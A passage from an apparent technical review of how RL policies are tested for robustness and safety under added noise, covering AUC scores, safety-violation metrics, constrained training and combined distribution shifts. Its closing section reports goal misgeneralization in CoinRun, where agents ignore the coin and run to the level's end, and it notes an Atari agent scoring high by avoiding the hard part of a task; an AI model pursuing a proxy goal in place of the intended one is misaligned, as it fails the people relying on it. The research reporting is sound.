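With only the levels 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the Walker2d policies trained with observation noise have an AUC of 0.2 × (3,683 + 3,036 + 1,304), or about 1,605, and those trained without noise have an AUC of about 1,437. At the noise levels Zhao and colleagues used for their own scores, the AUCs were 1,456 and 966, respectively. The AUC ranks the two groups in the opposite order from the return gap because a high return at each level raises the AUC, even if the return drops more between levels.

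The AUC gives every noise level in the range equal weight. This suits someone who considers them all equally likely, but not someone who expects noise near 0.2 and thinks 0.4 is very unlikely. The weighting also depends on whether noise is measured as variance or standard deviation, because evenly spaced variances of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 correspond to unevenly spaced standard deviations of 0, 0.45 and 0.63.

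Scores are comparable only if they are computed on the same levels. A policy with a constant return of 1,000 scores 600 on the levels 0, 0.2 and 0.4, but 500 on the levels 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, because the formula counts one step for every level, including the first.

The AUC also hides the shape of the curve. A policy with returns of 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 at the three levels has the same area as one that earns 2,000 throughout, even though the first loses half its return when the noise doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Publishing the return at every level avoids this problem and lets readers apply their own weights.

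### Does a high training return predict robustness?

Researchers commonly choose between algorithms by their training return. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this also selects robust policies. They correlated the training returns of seven PPO variants, including versions with smaller networks and a version trained against adversarial noise, with their AUC scores. They did this for five tasks and four kinds of test: observation noise, action noise, environment noise, and altered physical properties that stayed fixed for the whole episode.

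Eighteen of the 20 correlations were negative, so in most cases the variants that did best in training tended to be less robust. The correlations ranged from −0.95, for a running robot called *HalfCheetah* under observation noise, to 0.32, for a double pendulum with altered physical properties.

The evidence for a general rule is weaker than the count of 18 suggests. With seven variants, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only three of the 20 do. The correlations are also not independent, because they all use the same seven variants. The results are still a good reason not to use training return as a substitute for a robustness test.

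Overfitting is a plausible cause. As PPO trained on Walker2d, its training return and AUC at first rose together, but later the AUC fell while the training return kept improving. This suggests that the policy was adapting to details of its training environment. Measures against overfitting sometimes helped a lot. One such measure, an entropy bonus, gives PPO extra reward for keeping its choice of actions varied. On Walker2d under action noise, PPO had an AUC of 2,844 with the bonus and 846 without it. On the double pendulum under environment noise, though, the bonus lowered the score from 7,495 to 5,623.

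### Later results from Robust Gymnasium

Gu and colleagues tested PPO on HalfCheetah with Gaussian noise at standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15. They added the noise only in evaluation in one set of experiments, and in both training and evaluation in another. Returns fell in both sets as the noise increased, and faster when the policy had trained without noise, which agrees with the earlier results on Walker2d.

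Gu and colleagues published these results as graphs. Wibowo and colleagues give numbers for the policies that trained without noise:

| Noise channel | Return without noise | Return at 0.10 | Return at 0.15 | Loss from 0.10 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 5,751 | 901 | 616 | 285 points (32%) |
| Action | 5,751 | 3,790 | 3,072 | 718 points (19%) |

Observation noise again did more damage overall. At the first level, it reduced return by 84%, compared with 34% for action noise. Between 0.10 and 0.15, however, return fell by more points under action noise, because under observation noise there was little left to lose. A tester who measured only the gap between the two noisy levels could conclude that the policy was more sensitive to action noise.

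Wibowo and colleagues warn that noise with the same standard deviation may not disturb actions and observations equally. HalfCheetah's motor commands run from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.10 is a twentieth of the full range. Its observations include both joint angles and speeds. An error of 0.10 radians in an angle is almost six degrees, but an error of 0.10 in a large speed may hardly matter. A comparison at equal standard deviations therefore cannot establish that policies are inherently more sensitive to noise in observations than in actions.

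Doubling the noise within each channel avoids part of this problem, because a factor of two means the same in any unit. But the effect of doubling still depends on how severe the original noise was. If the original observation noise is already close to what the policy can tolerate and the original action noise is far below it, doubling each will reduce the return by very different amounts. Also reporting the return without noise, as Zhao and colleagues did for Walker2d, lets readers check for this.

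Gu and colleagues also doubled the standard deviation of the noise on Walker2d's actions, from 0.15 to 0.30. They used two safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which try to limit a safety cost while earning reward. The noise was also present during training, so the experiment compared policies trained at different noise levels rather than one fixed policy at two levels.

When Gu and colleagues added noise, one of the two algorithms, CRPO, quickly got worse, but the other, PCRPO, did better than it had without noise. They suggest that a suitable amount of noise in training may improve performance overall. The result comes from a single task and three training seeds, so it is weak evidence for a general benefit. When they added noise of 0.3 to the observations instead, both algorithms earned less reward.

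### When training in the target environment gives a worse policy

A reference policy shows what is achievable at doubled noise only if training at that level produces a good policy. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) shows that it may not. The title refers to a tennis player who practises indoors, without wind, and then plays better outdoors than someone who practised outdoors.

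Bono and colleagues built simplified versions of the video games *PacMan*, *Pong* and *Breakout*, small enough to list every state and the probability of every transition. To add noise, they added Gaussian random numbers to these probabilities and rescaled the results to sum to one. Transitions that were impossible in the original game, such as a ghost jumping to a distant square, became possible. They used standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. They drew new random numbers before each game and kept the altered probabilities fixed during it, although individual moves remained random.

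For each setting, the researchers trained one group of agents in the noisy game and another in the original game, then tested both in the noisy game. The agents used Q-learning and SARSA, two classic methods that keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state. Each result is an average over 500 trained agents, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain it.

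In many of the settings, the agents trained without noise did better than those trained in the noisy game. On one PacMan map, this held for both learning methods, both noise levels and two ways of exploring. The effect also appeared in Pong and Breakout, and in versions of PacMan where the ghosts could teleport. On another PacMan map, however, the agents trained in the noisy game did better.

Differences in exploration offer a partial explanation. Bono and colleagues recorded which combinations of state and action each group had tried during training. The two groups had mostly tried the same combinations where the agents trained without noise did better, but the overlap was smaller where those agents did worse. In those cases, the agents trained without noise may have lacked experience of situations that mattered in the noisy game. Noise can make learning harder by blurring the consequences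 of each action, but it can also expose the agent to states it would otherwise never see.

The experiments use small games and go from no noise to some noise, so they do not test a doubling. In a longer version of the paper, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) report similar results on PacMan for DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network. Zhao and colleagues had already found a related problem with PPO. Under observation noise on the double pendulum, policies trained with observation noise had an AUC of 161, while policies trained without any noise had 923. They noted that noise can make learning itself fail in some tasks.

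By definition, no policy, including the best one for a quiet environment, can do better in a noisy environment than the best policy for that environment. If agents trained in the noisy game do worse there than agents trained elsewhere, their training must have failed to find the best policy.

A weak reference policy makes the unavoidable part of the return gap look too large. In the cliff example, the return fell from −20 to −32. Suppose the reference policies had trained poorly and reached only −35. The calculation would then attribute 15 points of a 12-point drop to the environment, which is impossible, so the error would be easy to notice. But if they had reached −31 when −25 was possible, the calculation would attribute 11 points to the environment, and the result would look plausible.

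A tester can reduce the risk by running every available policy at the doubled noise level, including those trained with less noise, and using the highest return as the reference. Longer training or a different algorithm may raise it further. Apart from measurement error, the highest return is a lower bound on what is achievable. The unavoidable part of the gap is therefore no larger than the estimate, provided the tester knows the best return at the original noise level. Training at the doubled level is one useful way to search for a good policy, but it does not guarantee finding one.

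### When the new environment is easier

Out-of-distribution conditions are not always harder than those in training. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the return of Reacher policies trained on two starting situations improved from −27.2 without noise to −24.0 at variance 0.5. These were by far the worst Reacher policies. The others had returns between −11 and −14 without noise, and all of them got worse as the variance rose to 0.5.

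The cliff grid shows how noise can help a bad policy. Suppose a policy has learned the wrong action for one cell in the top row and keeps moving up against the outer wall there. The agent leaves the cell only when it slips in another direction, which takes about 13 moves on average at slip 0.1 and about 7 at slip 0.2. If the rest of the route is safe enough, doubling the noise raises the return, and the return gap is negative. The slips correct one of the policy's mistakes more often, but the policy is no better at handling noise.

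A small amount of noise can also raise a policy's return, even when twice as much lowers it sharply. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Cartpole in which the policy received images and also learned to predict the next state. They used five different numbers of starting situations. In all five cases, the average return was higher with observation noise of variance 0.001 than without noise. At variance 0.002, it was between 38% and 48% lower than at 0.001. These policies would have seemed robust if the experiment had compared only zero noise with 0.001.

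Changes other than noise can be harmless too. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from a driving simulator in which policies that steer from camera images faced new weather and lighting. A method called SVEA had a return of 98 in the mildest new conditions, compared with about 90 in training. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training figure from a published graph, so the improvement may not be real, but there was no sign of a loss. In the most severe conditions, the return was 22. Both sets of conditions were out-of-distribution, so a report that a policy "kept its performance out of distribution" could be accurate about the mildest conditions and omit the drop in the most severe ones.

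A tester can check whether a new environment is easier or a policy is unusually robust by running several other policies in both environments, including a simple one such as choosing actions at random. If nearly all of them improve, the new environment is probably easier. If only one policy improves, as in the Reacher example, the noise may be making up for a fault in that policy, and its return without noise will often show that it was already poor.

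## Experiments that measure safety violations under added noise

Under added noise, a policy can become more dangerous while keeping most of its return, or become safer by doing less.

### Ways of counting violations

Some studies count the steps with a violation instead of reporting the share of episodes with one. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a car that has to climb out of a valley, and add 1 to its cost on every step where its speed exceeds 0.06. Studies also commonly compare the average cost with a budget, as Bossens does, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones.

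These counts can change by very different amounts in the same experiment. GS and colleagues tested policies on *SafetyCar*, where a simulated car has to reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. For one policy, sensor noise at a setting of 0.05 raised the average cost by 28%, from 28.9 to 37.0. The share of episodes with a cost above the safety budget of 100 rose almost fivefold, from 3.0% to 14.2%. A study that compared only the average cost with the budget would have found no violation at either noise level.

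Noise can also hide an increase in violations by shortening episodes. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of a violation on each step, so that 63% of its 1,000-step episodes contain at least one. Noise then doubles the chance per step to 0.2%, but it also makes the robot fall over after 200 steps, which ends the episode. The share of episodes with a violation drops to 33%. Counting violations per step would show the increase. Early endings cannot hide violations this way in *Viability of Future Actions*, because an episode ends early only when the agent enters a forbidden state.

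### How random behaviour in training can make a policy cautious

*Viability of Future Actions* examines a side effect of the entropy bonus, which researchers use mainly to make the agent explore. Entropy is zero when the agent always picks the same action and reaches its maximum, ln n, when it picks among n actions with equal probability. The training objective becomes

expected return + α · (expected discounted sum of entropy),

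where the temperature α sets how much variety is worth compared with reward.

The researchers illustrate the effect on a small cliff grid where a fence blocks every move into the cliff. In most cells the agent can choose among four moves, so its maximum entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. Next to the cliff it has only three moves, and the maximum falls to ln 3, or 1.10. Each step there loses the agent up to 0.29α in entropy, where α is the temperature. The cliff is three cells wide, so walking directly above it loses up to 0.86α, while walking one row higher takes an extra step and lowers the reward by 1 point. At a temperature of 4, the entropy loss can reach 3.5, which makes the detour attractive. At 0.5 it is at most 0.43, which by itself is too little to justify the extra step.

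The effect also spreads outwards, though it fades with distance. An agent two rows from the cliff still has four moves, but it has a reason to make the move towards the cliff less likely, which lowers its entropy there too.

Most environments don't block the agent from entering forbidden states, so the agent is penalized for entering one. A large enough penalty provably makes the policy's most likely action safe wherever a safe action exists. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, because otherwise the entropy reward outweighs it. Ending the episode at a failure acts as an additional penalty, since the agent then collects no more entropy reward.

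For the test, the researchers removed the policy's own randomness by always taking its most likely action. The policy still kept the distance it had learned to keep from states with few safe actions. A random disturbance is less likely to cause a failure at that distance, even though the policy was not trained with such disturbances.

### Fewer failures, lower return

The researchers measured safety violations on two simulated robots. They trained 25 policies without noise at each of ten temperatures, then ran each policy for 100 episodes at every noise level. The noise was uniform, so a setting of 0.4 added a random number between −0.4 and 0.4 to every action.

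In *Pendulum*, a motor balances a pole that starts upright. The reward increases as the pole's lean gets closer to 40 degrees, but the motor is too weak to hold it at that angle, and an episode fails if the pole leans past 90 degrees. The motor's commands range from −2 to 2. The table gives the share of episodes that failed.

| Temperature | Noise 0.4 | Noise 0.8 | Noise 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 55% | 100% |
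| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Doubling the noise from 0.4 to 0.8 shows that the policies with the lowest temperature are fragile but reveals no difference among the others. Doubling it again, to 1.6, distinguishes a temperature of 0.2 from one of 0.5. As in the earlier calculation with a robot and a wall, a single doubling distinguishes between policies only if their margins lie in the right range.

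The safer policies earned less reward because, at higher temperatures, they kept the pole more upright, which is the safest position but is far from the 40-degree angle that earns the most reward.

The results were less regular for *Hopper*, a one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward and staying upright. Its commands range from −1 to 1, and a fall counts as a failure.

| Temperature | No noise | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.4 | Noise 0.8 |
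|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 24% | 56% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 1% | 18% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 15% | 15% | 40% |

Policies trained at a temperature of 1.0 had a violation gap of zero when the noise doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, the smallest gap in the table. But they failed more often at both noise levels than policies trained at 0.8, whose gap was 3 points. Raising the temperature helped up to a point, beyond which some policies fell even without noise.

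Higher temperatures also produced slower hopping, and some policies simply stood still, collecting only the reward for staying upright. The researchers call this arguably the most robust behaviour, and by the failure rate it is the most robust. But the failure rate counts these episodes as successes even though the robot has not done its task of moving forward. Part of the improvement at high temperatures may therefore come from robots that stood still.

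### A violation rate that falls as the policy breaks

The SafetyCar results show the same problem in a policy that did its task perfectly before the researchers added noise. GS and colleagues count safety violations separately from task failures, which are episodes in which the car stops early or otherwise does not achieve its objective. They compared PPO, its predecessor TRPO, and "Lagrangian" versions of both, which also try to keep the average safety cost below a limit. They added Gaussian noise only to the sensors and scaled it with the range of each reading.

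| Algorithm | Violations: no noise | 0.05 | 0.10 | Task failures: no noise | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.5% | 14.6% | 13.8% | 0% | 70% | 81% |
| TRPO | 19.7% | 20.5% | 22.0% | 0% | 71% | 83% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.7% | 18.5% | 20.4% | 10% | 83% | 88% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3.0% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 2% | 69% | 80% |

As Gaussian noise in its sensors increased, the PPO policy committed fewer safety violations but went from completing every episode to completing fewer than one in five. The share of episodes in which it completed the task and stayed within the safety budget fell from 80% without noise to 26% at a noise level of 0.05 and 16% at 0.10. With uniform noise, its violations also fell, to 14.6%, while task failures rose to 73%.

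The results only partly support the obvious explanation that a car passes fewer hazards when it gets nowhere. GS and colleagues report the rates of task failure, safety violation, and either one, from which we can work out how often both occur together. At a noise setting of 0.05, the PPO car exceeded its safety budget just as often when it failed the task as when it succeeded, in 14.6% of episodes in each case.

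A better explanation for all four policies is that the noisy readings may leave the car driving almost blindly, so its violations depend more on where the hazards are than on what it learned. The four violation rates started between 3% and 20% and ended between 14% and 22%. The two Lagrangian policies had learned to avoid hazards and lost that ability, so their rates rose sharply. PPO had learned to accept many violations on the way to its goal, and its rate fell. This is a guess based on four policies, each trained once, but it explains why the same noise can raise some violation rates and lower others.

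It would also explain why raising the noise from 0.05 to 0.10 changed every policy's violation rate by no more than 2 points, since most of the damage had already happened at 0.05. Noise in the car's actions, by contrast, had almost no effect. At 0.10, PPO still completed every episode, and its violation rate was 20.4%.

### Constraints learned without slips

The two Lagrangian policies, trained with a limit on their safety cost, lost most of their advantage as soon as the sensors became noisy. A gridworld experiment by Ma and colleagues shows one way this can happen. The agent must cross a grid of 4 rows and 6 columns, and each collision with an obstacle or the outer boundary adds 1 to its cost. The expected discounted cost must stay below 0.2. A short route passes close to the obstacles, and a longer one keeps away from them. The agent never slips during training, but in the test it has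 a 20% chance of slipping on each move.

Without slips, an agent never hits anything on either route. Both routes therefore meet the safety limit of 0.2, and the shorter one earns more reward. CRPO, the constrained algorithm that did badly with action noise in the Robust Gymnasium experiments, learned the shorter route, which risks breaking the limit when the ground is slippery. Staying well below the limit in training offered no protection, because that margin came from the absence of slips and not from the agent's choice of route.

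Ma and colleagues' own algorithm learned the longer route. It estimates each policy's worst-case return and cost over an uncertainty set around the training environment, so the agent has to allow for slips it has never experienced. If the worst-case cost exceeds the limit, the next update lowers it. Otherwise, the update raises the worst-case return. The algorithm keeps the best policy found so far that meets the limit. The experiment used three training seeds.

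The size of the uncertainty set is hard to choose. For the car in the valley, Ma and colleagues picked it by hand from five candidates. Larger sets tended to make the policy too cautious, and smaller ones made it behave much like a policy trained without robustness.

Bossens had already run into excessive caution in 2023, in a second 5-by-5 gridworld called *Safe Navigation 1*. The agent's average cost may not exceed 3, and an episode ends after 200 steps if it has not found the goal. The test again varied the probability that a move succeeds, with 20 trained policies per algorithm and 50 test runs per setting. The penalized score was

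average return − 500 · max(0, average cost − budget),

so an average cost just 0.1 over the budget takes off 50 points.

Policies trained without a constraint scored −9,444, exceeding the budget by about 19 on average. One robust variant, trained against the worst case for the safety cost, scored exactly −200 in every run. It stayed within its budget but never reached the goal. Policies trained with the same budget but no robustness scored −134, and only Bossens's algorithm did better, at −77. It starts from the estimated environment and gradually makes that environment harder, so the agent has time to learn the way to the goal before conditions become difficult.

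### Policies that use their whole budget

Constrained training often produces a policy whose average safety cost is right at the limit. If more risk brings more reward, the best permitted policy takes as much risk as the limit allows. Lagrangian methods push the policy toward the limit from both sides. They subtract a weighted safety cost from the reward, raising the weight while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the average is below.

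If a policy's average cost equals the budget at the training noise, any increase in cost breaks the limit. A policy whose average cost is below the budget can absorb some increase. By the earlier rule for rare failures on the cliff, a policy can stay within its budget when the slip probability doubles if its failures take one slip and use at most half the budget, or take two slips in a row and use at most a quarter.

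How severe a violation looks depends on the metric. Suppose the cost budget is 25 and a policy's cost is exactly 25 in every episode. If noise raises the cost to 26 in every episode, the average cost is only 4% over budget, but the share of episodes over budget rises from 0% to 100%.

The TRPO-Lagrangian car comes close to this situation. Its training limit was an average cost of 25, and its average in the test without noise was already 28.9. Sensor noise of 0.05 raised the average to 37.0, but action noise of 0.10 left it at 28.6, so a policy without slack is at risk only from noise that raises its cost.

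One method that builds in slack is Canary, by Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. It limits the share of episodes whose cost exceeds a budget d. Estimating a small share directly is difficult, because most batches of episodes contain few violations to learn from. Canary instead uses the average cost m and its standard deviation s across episodes. Cantelli's inequality guarantees that, whatever the shape of the distribution,

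P(cost > d) ≤ s² / (s² + (d − m)²)

as long as m is below d. To keep the right-hand side at or below a permitted share p, the policy needs

d − m ≥ s · √(1/p − 1).

For a permitted violation rate of 2%, the average cost must be seven standard deviations below the budget. About two would be enough if costs followed a Gaussian distribution, but the rule has to cover the worst possible distribution, so it is usually stricter than necessary. On *IcyLake*, a small frozen-lake grid, Tangri and Calliess varied the permitted rate and found that actual violation rates settled at between a quarter and half of it.

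Assuming a Gaussian distribution would have greatly underestimated the rate of safety violations in *EcoAnt*, where a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. The average cost settled about six standard deviations below the budget, which under a Gaussian distribution implies a violation in roughly one episode in a billion, but the actual rate was 0.2%.

The slack lowers the reward. The next table compares Canary with three other algorithms when safety violations are permitted in 2% of episodes. CPO directly limits the share of episodes with violations, CVaR-CPO limits the average cost of the worst episodes, and PPO applies no limit.

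| Algorithm | EcoAnt violations | EcoAnt return | IcyLake violations | IcyLake return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| CPO | 3.0% | 203 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| PPO | 69.4% | 1,321 | 30.8% | 1.00 |

On IcyLake, CVaR-CPO was exactly at the limit on average and earned much more reward than Canary, but about half of its training runs exceeded the limit, compared with 13% for Canary. In EcoAnt, Canary earned 6% of the unconstrained robot's reward, which raises the same question as the Hopper that stood still.

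Tangri and Calliess measured these rates during training and did not add noise afterwards. If the violation rate grew in proportion to the noise, a policy at half the permitted rate would just stay within the limit when the noise doubled. If the rate grew with the square of the noise, the policy would have to start at a quarter of the limit. The Gaussian calculation gave a far steeper increase for policies with wide margins, so even a policy that started at a quarter of the limit might exceed it.

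### When both gaps are close to zero

The TRPO-Lagrangian car also shows that small gaps in both return and violation rate don't establish that a policy is robust. When sensor noise doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, the car's average return fell only from −0.8 to −1.5 and its violation rate stayed at 14.2%, but the share of episodes in which it failed its task rose from 69% to 80%. Return and violation rate had already worsened sharply by 0.05, from 23.4 and 3.0% in the noise-free test, and changed little after that, so only the failure rate clearly showed the further decline.

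In another test, GS and colleagues randomly altered the car's physical properties before each episode. At the strongest setting, the return of the TRPO-Lagrangian policy fell from 23.6 to 20.9, while task failures rose only from 1.5% to 1.8%. The car still almost always met its objective, but less well, which a yes-or-no measure of success does not capture.

A policy's violation rate can also fall without any task failures. When GS and colleagues delayed the PPO car's actions by five time steps, its violation rate fell from 19.5% to 12.4%, and it still completed every episode. The delay may have made the car take safer paths or slowed it down. A reader would need the car's return to judge how much performance it lost in becoming safer.

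## What the result says about other kinds of change

Wibowo and colleagues point out that researchers often call a method robust to distributional shift after testing it under only a few particular changes. Doubling one noise parameter is one such change, and passing that test alone doesn't show whether a policy can handle a heavier load, a new camera or a goal in a different place.

### Five places where a change can enter

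Wibowo and colleagues divide each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five parts, any of which can change:

- **Initial state:** where the agent, the obstacles and the scenery are when an episode starts.
- **Observation:** how the state becomes a reading, which covers sensor noise and camera position.
- **Policy implementation:** how the machine computes the policy's actions, for example with numbers rounded to save memory.
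- **Transition dynamics:** what happens after the policy picks an action, which covers slips, motor noise, wind and mass.
- **Reward:** how the environment scores the outcome.

Doubling one noise parameter changes only one part of the environment. Doubling reward noise would not test a frozen policy's robustness, because the policy does not learn from its rewards. If the noise has a mean of zero, the policy's average return also stays the same.

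Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for policies that act on camera images, to see whether the same methods do well under different changes. The table gives success rates on simulated robot-hand tasks at the harder level of each change, for the five methods with a result in every column. The training figures are estimates from published graphs.

| Method | Training | New colours | Moving background and light | New camera view |
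|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 89% | 32% | 32% | 51% |
| PIE-G | 86% | 60% | 56% | 16% |
| SRM | 67% | 37% | 34% | 13% |
| SVEA | 51% | 23% | 20% | 10% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 1% | 22% |

PIE-G did best of the five methods with new colours, but SGQN succeeded three times as often as PIE-G with a new camera view. Across the five methods, the correlation between success rates for new colours and new camera views is −0.07, so one is almost useless for predicting the other. The correlation between success rates for new colours and moving backgrounds is above 0.99.

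That second correlation is unexpected under the classification, which puts new colours under the initial state and moving backgrounds under the dynamics. Success with one correlated almost perfectly with success with the other, probably because both change how the scene looks but not its geometry. Changes in the same part can also have very different effects. In the driving simulator discussed earlier, weather and road layout both belong to the initial state, but SVEA's return did not drop in mild new weather and fell from about 90 to 3.3 on new road layouts. The five parts are useful for describing what a test changed, but they are a poor guide to which results will carry over.

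Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own gridworld experiments, in which agents kept learning after the change, so they did not test frozen policies. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well its performance held up and recovered. When the obstacles started to move, DQN scored 0.84 and PPO 0.39. When the agent's view shifted by one cell, PPO scored 0.73 and DQN 0.53. With five runs per method, several of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

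### Disturbances that do not average out

Zero-mean noise redrawn at every step partly cancels out, but the effects of a heavier load, a slowly changing wind, a rare collision or a deliberate opponent may not.

The linear controller from the earlier calculation, with x′ = x + u + w and u = −Kx, shows how much this matters. Suppose a steady wind adds a constant push b at every step. On average, the distance x from the target settles where the correction cancels the push, at b/K, and the cost per step rises by

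b²/K² + b².

Every controller has to cancel the push, which adds b² to the cost. A controller that also estimated the push and subtracted it would avoid the b²/K² term. The controller that was optimal at both noise levels does not do this, so with b = 1 and a gain of 0.618, its avoidable cost is 2.62 per step.

Correlated noise has a similar effect. If neighbouring disturbances have a correlation of 0.9, fading geometrically over longer intervals, and the overall standard deviation stays the same, the cost is multiplied by

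(1 + 0.9(1 − K)) / (1 − 0.9(1 − K)).

| Disturbance | Cost, gain 0.618 | Cost, gain 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, standard deviation 1 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 1.3 |
| Independent noise, standard deviation 2 | 6.47 | 8.55 | 1.3 |
| Standard deviation 1 plus a constant push of 1 | 5.24 | 14.25 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation 1, correlation 0.9 | 3.31 | 9.42 | 2.8 |

Under a steady push or slowly varying noise, the sluggish controller's loss is almost three times the other's, instead of about a third higher. A doubled-noise test would not reveal this.

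An adversary can exploit the same weakness. Random pushes of +1 or −1 with equal probability have a standard deviation of 1, so they produce the costs in the top row. An adversary limited to pushes of the same size does the most damage to these two controllers by always pushing in one direction, which makes their costs 3.62 and 12.11 per step.

Rare shocks are a problem even for policies with a wide safety margin. If the robot that steers beside a wall has a margin of nine standard deviations, doubling the noise reduces the margin to four and a half, and the robot touches the wall in about 0.03% of 100-step episodes, which looks very safe. Suppose instead that the noise stays at its original level, but each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shock of twelve standard deviations towards the wall. The robot then hits the wall in 9.5% of episodes, although the shocks raise the overall standard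 deviation of the disturbances by only 7%.

### Kinds of randomness in Atari games

*STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) adds several kinds of randomness to four Atari games. It classifies randomness into five kinds: random replacement of the agent's actions, random events that do not depend on its actions, rules that change during play, images that the agent has to learn to interpret, and missing information. The unmodified games served as the baseline because they already require the agent to interpret images.

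The researchers tested two algorithms, DreamerV3 and STORM. Both learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and train their policy on its predictions. The researchers trained separate agents in each modified game, with three training seeds, so the scores measure how well an algorithm can learn under each kind of randomness, not how a frozen policy would react to it.

Rare events greatly lowered scores in *Boxing*. The two boxers swapped colours with a probability of 0.001 at each step, or six or seven times per episode. DreamerV3's average score fell from 84 to 43 and STORM's from 86 to 55, although the results varied widely between seeds.

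In *BankHeist*, where the player drives through cities robbing banks, STORM scored 1,016 in the normal game and DreamerV3 scored 562. When the game hid the city blocks in 75% of frames, STORM's score fell to 43 but DreamerV3's rose to 850. Barsainyan and colleagues found that DreamerV3 was staying near the city gates, robbing the closest banks and moving on to the next city. This avoided most of the difficulty, so its high score is weak evidence of how it would do if it had to navigate with the blocks hidden.

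The world models also failed to represent rare events. Barsainyan and colleagues repeated a single action for 1,000 steps in BankHeist, first in the normal game, then in a version that moved the player to another city with a probability of 0.001 per step. The actual variance of the game's states rose by about 300, while the predicted variance rose by 0.005 for DreamerV3 and 0.012 for STORM. The paper calls this a 300-fold underestimate, but 300 is a difference between variances, not a ratio. The models still missed almost all of the increase, so a policy trained on their predictions gets hardly any practice with the event.

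### Several changes at once

Several driving conditions can change at once, as when a car leaves the countryside and reaches the city after dark. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, studied such combinations in VISTA, a driving simulator that rebuilds realistic scenes from recorded drives. They varied five factors: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. The policies learned by imitation to steer from camera images, mostly in a single set of conditions. The researchers then changed one, two or three factors and ran 100 episodes of 200 steps, or about seven seconds each.

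One of their policies used image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained vision model. It trained on dry summer days in the countryside with other cars on the road, and it completed every test drive in those conditions.

| Test conditions | Success |
|---|---|
| Countryside, day (as in training) | 100% |
| Countryside, night | 92.1% |
| City, day | 60.6% |
| City, night | 84.8% |
| City, day, rain | 80.7% |

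The policy succeeded on 84.8% of night drives in the city, far above both its success rate in the city by day and the 52.7% it would have reached if the losses from night and city simply added up. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may make useful edges visible again at night.

Other combinations were much more harmful than each change alone. Averaged over the policies tested, changing from day to night reduced success by 31%, while changing from day to night and from spring to summer together reduced it by 81%. Some single changes were just as harmful. The paper's results include an 85% drop from autumn to spring, although its abstract calls the 31% drops for night and for city the largest from any single factor.

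The number of changes is a crude measure of difficulty. A policy that learned from images without pretrained features succeeded on 63% of drives after one change, 56% after two and 49% after three. The BLIP-2 policy stayed between 87% and 90%. Each average covers a different set of conditions, so the BLIP-2 policy's steady success rate does not mean that a third change was harmless.

These experiments suggest that the return gaps from two separate changes may not add up to the gap from making both changes at once, though none of the experiments added noise. A tester who has doubled the sensor noise and the motor noise separately still has to run the policy with both doubled to measure their combined effect.

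### Which change caused the drop?

When a study makes two changes together and reports one result, readers cannot tell how much each change contributed. Liu (2026) does this in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, which studies prediction rather than control. Liu trained neural networks on an oscillator driven by a randomly varying force. Some networks predicted both the oscillator and the force, while others predicted only the oscillator. For the out-of-distribution test, Liu doubled the noise in the force and tripled the rate at which it returns to zero (its damping).

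The median squared error rose by a factor of 1.82 for the networks that predicted both quantities, but was essentially unchanged (a factor of 1.00) for those that predicted only the oscillator. Liu takes this as evidence that networks trained to predict everything learn fragile representations, which follow the surroundings instead of the system of interest.

The extra noise could explain the result without any fragility. The change doubles the standard deviation of the noise in the force from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves the noise in the oscillator at 0.3. Even a perfect predictor cannot foresee the next random disturbance, so its squared error over both quantities is proportional to 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13 before the change and 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 after it. If the score covers everything a network predicts, a perfect predictor's error would therefore grow by a factor of 1.92. For a perfect predictor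 of the oscillator alone, the factor would be 1.00. Both figures are close to what Liu measured.

The two changes also have opposite effects on the variance of the force. In the long run, doubling the noise quadruples the variance, but tripling the damping divides it by about three. Testing the networks with only the noise doubled, only the damping tripled, and both changed would separate the effects. Comparing the error in each test with that of a perfect predictor would show how much of it was avoidable.

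### A policy that learned the wrong goal

Some changes make a task no harder but reveal that the policy learned to do something other than the task. The standard example comes from *CoinRun*, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on many levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

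Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. In another test they made the wall at the end of the level passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. This suggests the agent had learned to move right, not to look for the wall where the coin used to be.

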